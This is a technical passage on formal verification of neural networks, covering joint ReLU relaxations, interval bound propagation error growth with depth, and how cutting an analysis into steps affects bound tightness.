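Singh and colleagues divide the unstable neurons of a layer into groups of k and relax each group jointly. For each group, they enclose the possible inputs in a small polytope. They split this polytope into up to 2^k pieces, one for each on/off pattern, and take the convex hull of the pieces together with their outputs. With k = 1, this gives the triangle relaxation.

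In a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, where each pixel could change by up to 0.015, the box around the computed outputs had volume 4.5 × 10^14 when each neuron was relaxed separately with a triangle. Relaxing neurons jointly reduced the volume to 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with triples. The box has ten dimensions, one per output, so its sides were on average about eight times shorter with triples than with separate triangles.

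On the same network, the verifier kPoly proved robustness for 506 of 950 correctly classified images. DeepPoly, a fast verifier that keeps only two of the triangle's three sides, proved it for 259. DeepPoly took an average of 0.9 seconds per image, and kPoly took 464. Part of the increase in verified images comes from kPoly's extra linear programs rather than from grouping. In a direct comparison on 100 images and a small convolutional network, kPoly verified 20 images with separate triangles and 35 with joint relaxations.

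The gains were much smaller on networks trained to resist adversarial examples. On a residual network with over 100,000 neurons, trained for provable robustness, kPoly verified 245 images and DeepPoly 243.

The groups have to stay small because exact hulls quickly become unmanageable. Ma, Li and Bai (2024), in *ReLU Hull Approximation*, computed them for random input polytopes and estimated the volumes by sampling. The averages were:

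| Neurons in the group | Inequalities in the exact hull | Time for the exact hull | Volume with separate triangles, relative to the exact hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 0.001 seconds | 3 times |
| 3 | 394 | 0.4 seconds | 15 times |
| 4 | 38,000 | 10 minutes | roughly 75 times |

Separate triangles need only 12 inequalities for four neurons. The last column shows the resulting loss, which grows with the size of the group. There are also many groups to choose from, since a layer of 200 neurons contains about 1.3 million triples.

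Later tools therefore approximate the hull. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) applies a polynomial-time approximate hull algorithm to selected, overlapping groups of three to five neurons. It verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, and up to 34% more on networks with tanh, another S-shaped activation.

Ma and colleagues' tool, WraLU, takes the hull's lower faces directly from the ReLU's two linear pieces, then builds the upper faces from the edges and corners of the lower faces. For four neurons, it produced 80 inequalities in less than 1 millisecond, while PRIMA produced about 280 in 20 milliseconds. WraLU's polytopes were also smaller, with roughly four times the exact volume, compared with six times for PRIMA's. With WraLU inside PRIMA, verification took up to 50% less time and succeeded on a similar number of images.

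*Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) extends the approach to other activation functions. On a benchmark of 100 samples, its joint relaxation verified more than 40, while single-neuron relaxation verified fewer than 10. It also verified up to 20 more samples than PRIMA. It can handle groups of eight neurons in about ten seconds. On residual networks with 22,000 neurons, it verifies a sample within a minute.

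### Even an exact hull adds points

Even a verifier that could compute the exact convex hull of an entire layer's outputs would lose precision, because the ReLU can turn one polytope into a non-convex union of several. Any single convex polytope that contains this union must also contain points outside it.

The example network happens to escape this. Its hidden values (h1, h2) fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which is already convex. Mao and colleagues construct a network that does not. It has one input t in [−1, 1], and its first layer returns

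p = ReLU(t + 1) and q = ReLU(t).

As t increases, the point (p, q) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The convex hull of this bent path is a triangle that also contains (1, 1/2), the midpoint between the path's two ends. The rest of the network computes

2T·|p − 1| + 2T·|q − 1/2|

for some positive constant T. On the path this is never less than T, but at (1, 1/2) it is 0. A verifier that has only the hull cannot exclude 0, so its lower bound is too low by at least T. Since T can be any positive number, no fixed limit on the error holds for all networks.

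No method that relaxes each layer separately can avoid this, since the best it can compute is the exact hull. Relaxing several layers together helps only up to a point. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which relaxations covering that fraction have an arbitrarily large error. They do this by inserting layers that copy their input unchanged, until no group of jointly relaxed layers can span all the inserted ones.

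Dividing the problem into cases removes the error, because each case can be made small enough for the set to stay convex throughout. In the network above, the two cases t ≤ 0 and t ≥ 0 are enough. Mao and colleagues prove that, under the stopping rules they define, a search using exact layer hulls never needs more cases than one using single-neuron relaxations. But each case requires far more computation, and they leave a practical algorithm to future work.

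### Keeping the description short

Even where a polytope is exact, a verifier can seldom keep all its faces. According to Müller and colleagues, the computation needed for the exact hull grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the next layer would have to start from all the hull's inequalities. Verifiers therefore use a template, a fixed list of directions in which faces may lie. They compute how far the set extends in each direction and discard all other information about its shape.

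Singh et al. and Müller et al. use a template of this kind for the inputs of each group. Its directions are all the combinations of the group's variables with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, except all zeros. A group of k neurons therefore has 3^k − 1 directions, which is 8 for a pair and 242 for a group of five. For a pair, the directions include a + b and a − b, so this template represents the diamond in the example exactly, while a template with only the axis directions would give the square.

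An affine map can turn a face so that it no longer matches any direction in the template. Suppose the layer after h1 and h2 returned p = h1 and q = 3·h2. The triangle of hidden values would become one with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 6), and its long side would lie on the line 3p + q = 6. The template has no face in that direction. Its tightest bounds, which include p ≤ 2, q ≤ 6 and p + q ≤ 6, allow the point (2, 4), where 3p + q is 10. All of this excess comes from fitting the result to the template, because the affine map itself is exact. The best template directions depend on what the later layers compute.

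With boxes, the loss at the affine map comes from enclosing the result in a new box. This enclosure keeps the description at two numbers per neuron.

A zonotope gains one noise symbol at every unstable neuron. The nine-layer digit classifier could add up to 1,800 symbols to the initial one per pixel, so verifiers may merge some of the generators into a box. In the example, the symbols e3 and e4 contribute e3/2 + e4/2 to s and e3/2 − e4/2 to d. Replacing these contributions with two independent errors, each between −1 and 1, leaves the ranges of s and d unchanged. But the e4 terms no longer cancel in y = s + d, so the bounds on y widen from [−2, 4] to [−3, 5].

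## How fast does the error grow with depth?

A single box between the layers of the example network doubles the width of the interval for s. In a deep network, the verifier adds excess at many layers, and each layer also processes the excess from earlier layers. The total excess may level off, grow steadily or grow exponentially, depending on how much the layers stretch the excess they receive and how much each new enclosure adds.

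### The error recurrence

Let R_k be the reachable set of layer k and S_k the verifier's enclosure of it. The error e_k is the largest distance from any point of S_k to R_k. If e_k is 0.1, every point of S_k lies within 0.1 of a value that layer k can produce. The verifier starts from the exact input set, so e_0 = 0.

Suppose layer k stretches the distance between any two points of S_(k−1) by a factor of at most L_k. Suppose also that every point of the new enclosure S_k lies within δ_k of the image of S_(k−1). Now take any point z of S_k:

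- Within δ_k of z lies the image of some point p of S_(k−1).
- Within e_(k−1) of p lies a point q that the network can produce at layer k − 1.
- The layer maps p and q to points at most L_k·e_(k−1) apart, and the image of q belongs to R_k.

Adding the two distances gives

e_k ≤ L_k·e_(k−1) + δ_k.

Applying this to each layer in turn, up to layer K, gives

e_K ≤ δ_K + L_K·δ_(K−1) + L_K·L_(K−1)·δ_(K−2) + … + L_K·…·L_2·δ_1.

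Only the later layers stretch a given layer's excess, so an excess from the first layer passes through the most stretching. If every layer has the same L and the same δ, the sum behaves as follows:

- With L = 1/2, it stays below 2δ at any depth.
- With L = 1, it equals K·δ, so it grows steadily.
- With L = 2, it equals (2^K − 1)·δ, which is 1,023δ after ten layers.

In the example network, the recurrence overestimates the error after the second and third layers. Every layer uses boxes, and the distance between two points is their largest coordinate difference. The first box adds the corner (2, 2), whose nearest reachable point is (1, 1), so e_1 = δ_1 = 1. The layer that computes s and d has L_2 = 2, and its box adds δ_2 = 1, so e_2 ≤ 3. The output y = s + d has L_3 = 2 and adds nothing, so e_3 ≤ 6. The actual value of e_2 is 2, and e_3 is also 2 because interval bound propagation returns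 [−2, 6] for y instead of [0, 4]. The bounds are larger because the recurrence multiplies each error by the next layer's largest stretch factor, whatever the error's direction.

### Shrinking layers can still have growing boxes

When L is below 1, the sum stays bounded only if the δ_k stay bounded too, and with boxes they often don't. If a layer rotates a square of radius r by 45 degrees, the corners of the new bounding box lie at distance r from the rotated square. The excess is proportional to the size of the set that the verifier encloses, which includes all the excess from earlier layers.

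Suppose δ_k is at most c times the radius of S_(k−1), and the reachable sets never have a radius above ρ. The radius of S_(k−1) is then at most ρ + e_(k−1), so the recurrence becomes

e_k ≤ (L + c)·e_(k−1) + c·ρ.

This guarantees a bounded error only if L + c is below 1.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* gives an example in which every step shrinks distances but the boxes grow without limit. The matrix has rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6), so it turns the plane by 45 degrees and shortens every vector by about 15%. Each step also adds half of a new input, between −ε and ε, to both coordinates. The true state stays within about 4.7ε of the origin. But the absolute values in each row sum to 1.2, so each step multiplies the box's radius by 1.2 and adds 0.5ε. The radius after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1), which is about 22,700ε after 50 steps. Here L and c are both about 0.85.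 If the verifier uses discs instead of boxes, the radius stays below 4.7ε.

The example describes a recurrent network, which applies the same layer at every time step. The number of steps corresponds to depth in a feedforward network.

### Wider intervals loosen the next relaxation

Relaxing the ReLU creates a similar feedback. On the interval [−r, r], the upper edge of the triangle is (x + r)/2, and its largest gap from the ReLU is r/2, at x = 0. If earlier errors widen the interval by e at each end, this gap grows by e/2. An earlier error therefore passes through the layer and also loosens the layer's relaxation.

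Errors can also make a verifier treat a stable neuron as unstable, which adds a new source of error. Suppose the example network had another neuron that computed ReLU(s − 2). Since s never exceeds 2, this neuron always returns 0, and a verifier with the exact range of s would treat it exactly. Interval bound propagation gives s the range [0, 4], so the neuron's input range is [−2, 2], and a triangle on that interval has a largest gap of 1. With separate triangles in the earlier layer, the upper bound on s is 3, so the input range is [−2, 1] and the largest gap is 2/3.

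*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) states that tighter bounds on the inputs of neurons leave fewer of them unstable, so the analysis needs fewer approximations. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) states that passing weak interval bounds through the layers makes the relaxation of the whole network significantly weaker.

*DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback the "dual overestimation effects" and follows it through a small network with two inputs in [−1, 1], two hidden layers of two sigmoid neurons each, and two outputs. The verifier encloses each sigmoid between two straight lines. It computes the exact input range of the first hidden layer, [−2, 2] for both neurons, and the overestimation begins after that.

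| Quantity | True range | Computed range | Extra width | Extra width as a share of the true width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to neuron 1 of the second hidden layer | [0.857, 3.142] | [0.684, 3.304] | 0.335 | 15% |
| Input to neuron 2 of the second hidden layer | [−0.266, 1.266] | [−0.432, 1.429] | 0.329 | 21% |
| Output 1 | [0.127, 0.392] | [0.039, 0.495] | 0.191 | 72% |
| Output 2 | [−1.301, −0.924] | [−1.394, −0.746] | 0.271 | 72% |

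Wu and colleagues report the percentages and conclude that the overestimation increases drastically from layer to layer. However, the extra width decreases from the second hidden layer to the outputs. The percentage rises mainly because the sigmoid compresses its input, which makes the true ranges shrink much faster than the extra width.

The excess still depends on which lines bound the sigmoids. With different lines around the same sigmoids, it fell to 14% and 17% at the second hidden layer and from 72% to 49% at the second output.

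A verifier can't avoid the feedback by using each neuron's true input range, because computing that range is as hard as verifying the network. DualApp instead estimates a second, narrower interval by running sampled inputs through the network. It then chooses lines that fit closely on the narrow interval and remain valid on the wide one. Wu and colleagues compared the largest perturbation that each tool could certify, averaged over 100 images. On handwritten-digit classifiers with four, five, six and eight layers, DualApp's average was 11%, 17%, 19% and 67% larger than that of an earlier tool, RobustVerifier. It was 2%, 3%, 3% and 19% larger than that of NeWise, a stronger competitor. These results fit the idea that the feedback gets worse with depth, although each figure comes from a single network. But on images of clothing, NeWise did 3% better than DualApp at eight layers.

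### Random orthogonal layers

For one family of networks, it is possible to calculate the growth almost exactly. An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths and angles, as a rotation or a reflection does. Krukowski and colleagues consider a network of such layers, all of width n, without activation functions. They show that interval bound propagation multiplies the radius of the box by about

√(2n/π)

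at every layer, while the true box hull grows by that factor only once, however many layers there are.

The proof starts from a box of radius 1. After one layer, the radius of output i is the sum of the absolute values in row i of the matrix. Each row of an orthogonal matrix has length 1, so a typical entry has a size of around 1/√n. If the matrix is random, each row is equally likely to point in any direction, and the average size of an entry is close to √(2/(πn)). Adding n of these gives a radius of about √(2n/π).

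The sum is usually close to this average. Krukowski and colleagues give its variance as about 1 + 1/π for wide layers, but the correct limit is 1 − 3/π, or about 0.045, so the sums are even more concentrated than the proof requires. All coordinates of the new box therefore have nearly the same radius, and the next layer multiplies them by nearly the same factor. After k layers the radius is about (2n/π)^(k/2).

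To find the true box hull, we multiply the matrices before applying them to the box. The product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, and if the matrices are random and independent, each row of the product points in a random direction. The whole network then acts on the original box like a single random layer, and the radius of the hull is about √(2n/π).

With n = 100, the factor is 7.98. After four layers, interval bound propagation gives a radius of about 7.98^4 ≈ 4,053, while the true radius is about 8. The computed box is therefore about 508 times too wide in every coordinate. After ten layers it is about 130 million times too wide. All of this excess comes from enclosing the set in a new box at each layer, because L_k = 1 in ordinary distance for every layer, so the layers themselves do not stretch the set.

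The theorem as stated covers any sequence of orthogonal maps, but the proof only works for random ones. A layer that only reorders its inputs is orthogonal and leaves a box of radius 1 unchanged. At the other extreme, an orthogonal matrix whose entries are all ±1/√n multiplies the radius by √n, which is 10 for n = 100. The layers also have to be independent. If the second layer inverts a random first layer, the true set is the original box of radius 1, but interval bound propagation gives a radius of about 64.

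### Random weights and ReLUs

Krukowski and colleagues chose orthogonal layers because some deep networks start training from them. Other networks start from independent Gaussian weights, and the same factor appears in them. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines the tightness of a network as the radius of the true box hull divided by the radius from interval bound propagation. A tightness of 1 means the bounds are exact, and 0.001 means they are a thousand times too wide.

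For two linear layers with Gaussian weights and n neurons between them, Mao and colleagues calculate the ratio of the average radii exactly. For large n, the ratio is close to √(π/(2n)), the reciprocal of the orthogonal factor. With 500 neurons it is 0.056, so the bounds are about 18 times too wide. For deeper linear networks, they prove that the tightness falls at least exponentially with depth. They count the loss once for every two layers in this proof. For four layers of width 100, the proof therefore guarantees bounds at least 64 times too wide, well below the factor of 508 in the orthogonal calculation.

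A ReLU reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. In a random network, it switches off about half the neurons, which leaves half as many paths whose contributions could cancel. For two layers, the factor falls from √(2n/π) to √(n/π). Mao and colleagues measured convolutional ReLU networks before training and found that tightness still fell exponentially with depth and more slowly with width.

Scaling all the weights down doesn't reduce the relative error, because it shrinks the true hull and the computed box by the same factor. Even if a developer chooses initial weights that keep the boxes the same size from layer to layer, the boxes will still be too wide by a factor that grows exponentially with depth.

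### Replacing every ReLU by a line

Papamichail and colleagues replace every ReLU with the upper edge of its triangle, using the input intervals from interval bound propagation. These edges are straight lines, so the whole network becomes a single affine map. For each input, the map's output is one of those the triangle relaxation allows, so the largest gap between the map's output and the original network's is a lower bound on the relaxation's worst error.

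They bound this largest gap from both sides. The lower bound is the gap at a single input, zero. The upper bound is the largest upper bound that interval bound propagation gives at the last layer, taken from the same intervals they wrongly describe as the smallest possible. This upper bound can become very loose in a deep network, so it may rise exponentially even if the gap does not. Evidence that the gap itself grows exponentially has to come from the lower bound.

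To show that the lower bound grows exponentially, Papamichail and colleagues write the affine map's output at zero as a sum of matrix products. Each matrix is a layer's weights multiplied by the slopes of its relaxed ReLUs. They argue that the longest product dominates the sum and grows exponentially if every entry of every matrix has an absolute value of at least 1.

That condition isn't enough, because positive and negative terms can cancel. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1) satisfies it, but its square is zero. The argument would work for matrices with only positive entries, but boxes cause no wrapping in such networks either.

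The experiment used 30 random networks, one for each depth, starting at one hidden layer. Each layer had between 2 and 100 neurons, with random weights and biases between −1 and 1. The 100 inputs ranged over a box of radius 0.025 around zero. Both bounds grew exponentially with depth. The condition in the argument can't explain this growth, since the weights are at most 1 in size and the slopes of unstable neurons are below 1.

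The width of the layers can make the error grow exponentially with depth. With weights drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], a layer with n inputs multiplies the typical size of a value by about √(n/3). For the average width of 51, that factor is about 4, so even with a slope of 1/2, values still double at every layer. But the outputs of the original network also grow exponentially under such weights, so an exponentially growing gap doesn't show that the relaxation gets worse relative to the output.

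Papamichail and colleagues try to settle this by dividing the average gap over 100,000 sampled inputs by the upper bound for the same network. The ratio rose steadily with depth, and they conclude that the gap grows faster than the output range. But they drew the samples from the whole cube [−1, 1]^100 and computed the relaxation for a much smaller box of radius 0.025. The chance that a sample falls inside that box is 0.025^100, or about 10^−160, so practically all of them lay outside it. There, the lines no longer lie above the ReLUs and neither bound applies. The averages therefore show how inaccurate a linear approximation is far outside its range, and they can't be compared with the two bounds. The exponential rise of the bounds doesn't depend on the samples.

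A second experiment, on the effect of the input radius, avoids this problem. It used two trained classifiers, one for handwritten digits with a single hidden layer and one for images of clothing with two hidden layers. For one image from each class, Papamichail and colleagues raised the radius from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and drew 10,000 samples from inside the box at each radius. The average gap grew linearly with the radius on both networks.

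The triangle explains why. Suppose that a neuron in the first hidden layer has the input c at the centre of the box, and that a radius of ρ lets this input vary by ρ·m in either direction. Once the neuron is unstable, the largest gap of its triangle is

ρ·m/2 − c²/(2ρ·m).

The second term becomes negligible as ρ grows, which leaves a straight line. These networks are too shallow to show how depth affects the error. Papamichail and colleagues chose random networks for the depth experiment because they expected deeper networks trained on the same data to contain redundant neurons, which would inflate the error.

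### What each measure of looseness hides

The exact output range of a large network is infeasible to compute, so researchers compare their bounds with an estimate. Krukowski and colleagues use the smallest box containing the outputs for 1,000 random inputs. This box always lies inside the true hull, so the comparison overstates how loose the bounds are.

Measuring the error against randomly sampled outputs can greatly overstate it when there are many inputs. For example, a function that adds up 784 pixel changes, each between −1 and 1, has a maximum of 784. If the changes are drawn uniformly at random, the sum has a standard deviation of about 16, and the largest of 1,000 samples is typically around 52. A method that returned the exact interval would therefore appear to be about 15 times too loose. Searching for extreme outputs, as an adversarial attack does, gives a better estimate of the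 true range than random sampling.

The choice of output also affects the measured error. Krukowski and colleagues measure the width of the predicted probabilities, which can't exceed 1. On networks trained in the usual way, interval bound propagation reached that limit at fairly small perturbations, so any further growth in the bounds doesn't show up in this measure.

A relative error depends on its denominator. Wu and colleagues divide by the true width, so their percentages rise when a layer compresses its input, even if the excess shrinks. Papamichail and colleagues divide by a bound from interval bound propagation, which may be exponentially too large, so their ratio could stay small even when the gap is many times larger than the true output range.

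Mao and colleagues compute their tightness measure for an infinitely small perturbation, which leaves every neuron's on/off state fixed, so it captures the wrapping in the affine maps but not the effect of neurons that change state. They checked it against exact values on a small digit classifier. The average discrepancy was at most 0.5% for perturbations up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1.

The share of properties that a verifier proves is the most practical measure, but it only records which side of a threshold each bound falls on. In the trained networks of Papamichail and colleagues, the average gap grew linearly with the radius, but the share of samples that the original and relaxed networks classified differently stayed low and then jumped, approaching 100% at a radius of about 0.5. A plot of that share alone would suggest that the relaxation failed suddenly.

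This share also depends on both how loose the bounds are and how robust the network is. Mao and colleagues list one image classifier whose boxes are about 30 times too wide and another whose boxes are only about 1.2 times too wide. More precise verifiers proved robustness on 62% of the images for the first and 51% for the second.

### Measurements on trained networks

Calculations for random weights are weak evidence about a particular trained network. Tang (2022) found in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* that the tightness of linear relaxations can depend heavily on the trained network's configuration.

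Mao and colleagues measured the tightness of a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. After adversarial training, which uses no interval bounds, the tightness was 0.001 or 0.007, depending on the size of the training perturbations. Interval bound propagation therefore gave boxes about 1,000 or 140 times too wide after four layers. Training against the interval bounds raised the tightness to between 0.80 and 0.98.

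Depth has no simple effect on the tightness of the boxes when networks are trained with interval bounds. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers this way and found that tightness fell quickly up to seven layers, then rose again. The deepest networks also fitted their training data less well, which suggests that keeping the boxes tight had reduced their accuracy.

The most recent measurements, in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (November 2026), cover error growth over time steps. The models have only two layers, but they read film reviews word by word, so a review of several hundred words takes several hundred steps. The paper measures looseness as the drop in the winning class's lead that interval bound propagation computes, divided by the largest true drop for a very small perturbation.

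In one group of models, which includes the sequence model Mamba, each step multiplies every coordinate of the state by its own nonnegative number, so boxes don't wrap. The bounds were still loose by factors of 508 to 178,000 because of losses within each step, but the looseness hardly changed with length. When the text in front of the review grew from 256 to 4,096 words, the median looseness changed by a factor of 0.69 to 1.06.

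Another type of model rotates pairs of coordinates at every step. With boxes, the looseness of its bounds was about 5 × 10^65 on the review alone. With 1,024 extra words, the bounds exceeded the largest number the computer could represent on almost every review. With discs, on the same weights and reviews, the looseness stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length.

LSTMs and GRUs, two older kinds of recurrent network, mix the coordinates of the state in less regular ways. On the median review, the true effect of a small change died out over time, while the matrices of absolute values that determine the size of the box had an average growth factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per word. When the perturbed word was 128 or more words from the end, interval bound propagation could not certify the prediction even for the smallest perturbation tested, 10^−12.

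## What does each cut cost, and is a single uncut analysis always tighter?

A verifier can analyse several layers together and enclose the set in a new box only at a few cuts, instead of after every layer. The excess then depends on how many cuts there are and where they lie.

In the random orthogonal networks of the previous section, the layers between two cuts act like a single random layer if the verifier multiplies their matrices first. Each cut therefore costs one factor of √(2n/π), and c cuts make the bounds too wide by a factor of

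(2n/π)^(c/2).

For layers of width 100, this factor is about 8 with one cut and 64 with two, whether the network has ten layers or a thousand. The positions of the cuts don't matter here because every block is random.

How much a cut loosens the bounds depends on the number of neurons at the cut. Between two linear layers with Gaussian weights, the loosening factor for a cut through 50 neurons is about a third of the factor for a cut through 500.

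In a network with more structure, the positions can matter more than the number. Take eight turns of 45 degrees, starting from the square of radius 1 and ending with a box after the eighth turn:

| Cuts after turns | Number of cuts | Final radius |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 | 7 | 16 |

A block with an even number of turns maps the square onto itself, so a box at its end adds nothing. A block with an odd number of turns leaves the square standing on a corner, and the box around it is √2 times as wide. A single cut in the wrong place therefore doubles the radius, even though three cuts in the right places leave it unchanged.

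### Cutting the example network

With triangle relaxations at both ReLUs and no cut, a linear program gives the exact range [0, 4] for y. Because the program includes both s = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2, it maximises and minimises 2·h1.

If we cut the network at s and d and pass on only a box, the triangles give s in [0, 3] and d in [−2, 2], so y = s + d lies in [−2, 5]. The value 5 requires s = 3 and d = 2. The box allows this combination because it drops the constraints between s and d, but even the relaxed first part rules it out, since d is at most 1 when s = 3, and s = 2 when d = 2.

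A cut one layer earlier does not loosen the bound on y. The box for h1 and h2 is [0, 2] × [0, 2], so 2·h1 still lies in [0, 4]. But this cut loosens the bound on s, because the box allows h1 = h2 = 2.

| Analysis with triangles | s | y |
|---|---|---|
| Uncut | [0, 3] | [0, 4] |
| Box at h1 and h2 | [0, 4] | [0, 4] |
| Box at s and d | [0, 3] | [−2, 5] |
| Box at s and d, with bounds on s + d | [0, 3] | [0, 4] |
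| Exact | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |

The fourth row adds the direction s + d to the template. The verifier also computes the largest and smallest values of s + d that the first part can produce, which are 4 and 0, and passes them on as two more inequalities, which removes the loss. If only linear layers follow the cut, the direction to add is the row of weights that leads from the cut to the output. If ReLUs follow, the most useful directions depend on which neurons are active, and a short list may not be enough.

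Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, choose directions automatically from the layer before the cut. Suppose the set before a layer satisfies Cx ≤ t and the layer computes z = Wx + b with an invertible W. Then x = W⁻¹(z − b), so the set after the layer satisfies

CW⁻¹z ≤ t + CW⁻¹b.

The rule transforms the faces with the layer's weight matrix W, so the template C becomes CW⁻¹. In the example, the box for h1 and h2 has faces in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and W⁻¹ is W/2. The new directions are (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2), the directions of s + d and s − d. The rule gives the missing direction without using the weights of the layer that needs it.

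When W has no inverse, Entesari and Fazlyab use its pseudo-inverse, which gives reasonable directions but doesn't determine how far the set extends in each. They find the extents by maximising along each direction over the original input set, through all the steps at once. They don't feed the polytope from one step into the next, partly because fast verifiers work best on boxes and would need a linear program for every bound on a general polytope. Their method therefore uses the template to describe the set at each step, without cutting the analysis there.

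### When an uncut analysis is at least as tight

In *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) study networks applied repeatedly, with each step's output used as the next step's input. A recursive analysis cuts between steps and encloses the state each time. A one-shot analysis treats all the steps as one deep network and encloses only the last state.

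They prove that one-shot analysis is at least as tight as analysis with cuts for any separable verifier. A separable verifier computes bounds by solving an optimisation problem in which each layer has its own constraints linking its inputs to its outputs. The constraints of two layers may share the values that pass between them but no auxiliary variables. The linear program with triangle relaxations is separable, and so are complete verifiers for ReLU networks, because they are equivalent to an exact encoding with one binary variable per ReLU.

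Their Lemma 1 proves this. Let x be the input, z the values at the cut and y the output. Let P be the constraints of the layers before the cut and Q those of the layers after it.

- The uncut analysis maximises y over all (x, z, y) for which x is in the input set, (x, z) satisfies P and (z, y) satisfies Q.
- The cut analysis first finds how far z extends in each template direction, subject to P. This gives an enclosure S. It then maximises y over all (z, y) for which z is in S and (z, y) satisfies Q.
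- Take any (x, z, y) that the uncut analysis allows. Its z satisfies P together with x, so it can't extend further in any template direction than the bounds that define S. Therefore z is in S.
- The pair (z, y) still satisfies Q, because Q involves neither x nor the auxiliary variables of P.
- The cut analysis therefore allows every y that the uncut analysis allows, and its maximum is at least as large. The same holds for the minimum and for every other direction of the output.

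Chen and colleagues write the cut problem with a separate copy of the first part for each face of S. The loss arises because each copy may use a different input. In the example network, one input gives s = 3 and another gives d = 2, and the second part then combines the two. Adding faces to S allows fewer such combinations.

"Tighter" in the lemma means tighter or equal, and the cut at h1 and h2 gives equality for y. Applying the lemma to each cut in turn extends it to any number of steps.

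### Where the uncut analysis can lose

Chen and colleagues also give a counterexample for a verifier that isn't separable. They trained a ReLU network to imitate a Rayleigh–Duffing oscillator, which has two state variables. The one-shot boxes were tighter with backward linear bounds, which trace an output back through the layers to the input, but with forward linear bounds they were looser after only two steps. A forward method keeps just one lower and one upper linear function of the inputs for each neuron, so it can lose cancellations that a cut restores by making the hidden values the new inputs.

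Another exception arises because the lemma uses the same constraints Q in both analyses. A verifier normally builds the relaxation of a ReLU from the computed range [l, u] of its input. A cut widens those ranges, so the two analyses end up with different constraints.

For triangles, the lemma still holds when the verifier recomputes every range with the triangle program, as Chen and colleagues do in their main experiment. Each triangle is a convex hull, so the triangle for a narrower range lies inside the one for a wider range. Just after the cut, the uncut analysis has ranges no wider than those of the cut analysis, so its triangles lie inside the cut analysis's triangles. Its ranges at the next layer are therefore no wider either, and the same argument applies at each later layer up to the output.

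The argument fails for verifiers that keep only one lower side of the triangle and choose it based on the range [l, u]. A common rule minimises the area of the relaxation by keeping y ≥ x if u is larger than −l, and y ≥ 0 otherwise. Narrowing the range can change which side is kept, and the new relaxation then contains points that the old one excluded.

The example network shows the effect if it has one more neuron,

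r = ReLU(y − 1.75),

whose true range is [0, 2.25]. Let the verifier use h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0 as the lower sides in the first layer, where both choices have the same area. The ranges of s, d and y are then the same as with triangles.

- Without a cut, y − 1.75 lies in [−1.75, 2.25]. The upper end is larger in size, so the verifier keeps r ≥ y − 1.75. The smallest y is 0, so the lower bound on r is −1.75.
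- With a box at s and d, y − 1.75 lies in [−3.75, 3.25]. The lower end is larger in size, so the verifier keeps r ≥ 0, and the lower bound on r is 0.

Only the cut gives the exact lower bound, though the uncut analysis has the better upper bound, at 2.25 against 3.25. The verifier could replace −1.75 with 0 because a ReLU never returns a negative number. But if a later layer uses r, a backward method substitutes the line y − 1.75 for r, not the corrected number.

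The lemma holds again if both analyses use the same lower side. It also holds if each analysis searches for the best slope and the search succeeds, because any slope used in the cut analysis is also available in the uncut one. Backward linear bounds are separable once the slopes are fixed, but the proof does not cover slopes that are chosen automatically.

In *TTT*, Sidrane and Tumova (2024) limit the result to a "fixed, separable" method, for which they call uncut analysis the tightest option. They also note that a short analysis can be tighter than a long one if it starts from a tighter set. The lemma doesn't rule this out because it compares analyses that start from the same set.

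### How much uncut analysis gains in practice

The main experiment of Chen and colleagues uses a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained to imitate a controlled cart with a pole balanced on it. Each application of the network advances the motion by 0.05 seconds. Within 8 steps, the bounds computed with triangles and a box at every step became too loose to be useful. The one-shot boxes remained informative for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds of motion. For the first 8 steps, the linear programs took 161.3 seconds in one shot and 3.1 seconds with cuts, a factor of 52.

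A weaker relaxation reduced the benefit. Chen and colleagues used one, backward linear bounds, on a second cart-pole model with a separate neural controller and random disturbances. One-shot analysis was again tighter and took 2.22 seconds, compared with 1.01 for the analysis with cuts, but after three steps both sets of bounds were too loose. Removing the cuts doesn't remove the relaxation error within each step.

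On the oscillator, Chen and colleagues brought the recursive sets closer to the one-shot sets by replacing the box template, which has four faces in the plane, with a polytope of eight faces. Finding a good set of faces in many dimensions remains difficult, and every added face requires another optimisation at each step.

An earlier comparison, *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021), tried a compromise. It analysed physical systems with neural controllers, enclosing the smooth parts of the physics between piecewise linear functions. At most steps, the program computed a quick one-step box. At selected steps, it computed a box through several steps at once and restarted from that box.

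One task was to prove that a pendulum's angle stays above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps. Computing a box at every step gave bounds too loose to prove this, but multi-step analyses ending at steps 10, 20 and 25 succeeded. For the larger of two controllers, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the proof took just under 12 minutes, while the failed one-step analysis took less than 4.

Multi-step analysis helped some systems more than others. It helped less for models of a car and of a cart stabilised by a rotating mass, partly because the problems were so large that Sidrane and colleagues had to restart after every 5 steps. For an adaptive cruise control system, even 20-step analyses brought only a modest improvement, which they attribute to the system itself. This fits the rotation example, where the looseness added by a cut depends on what the layers do.

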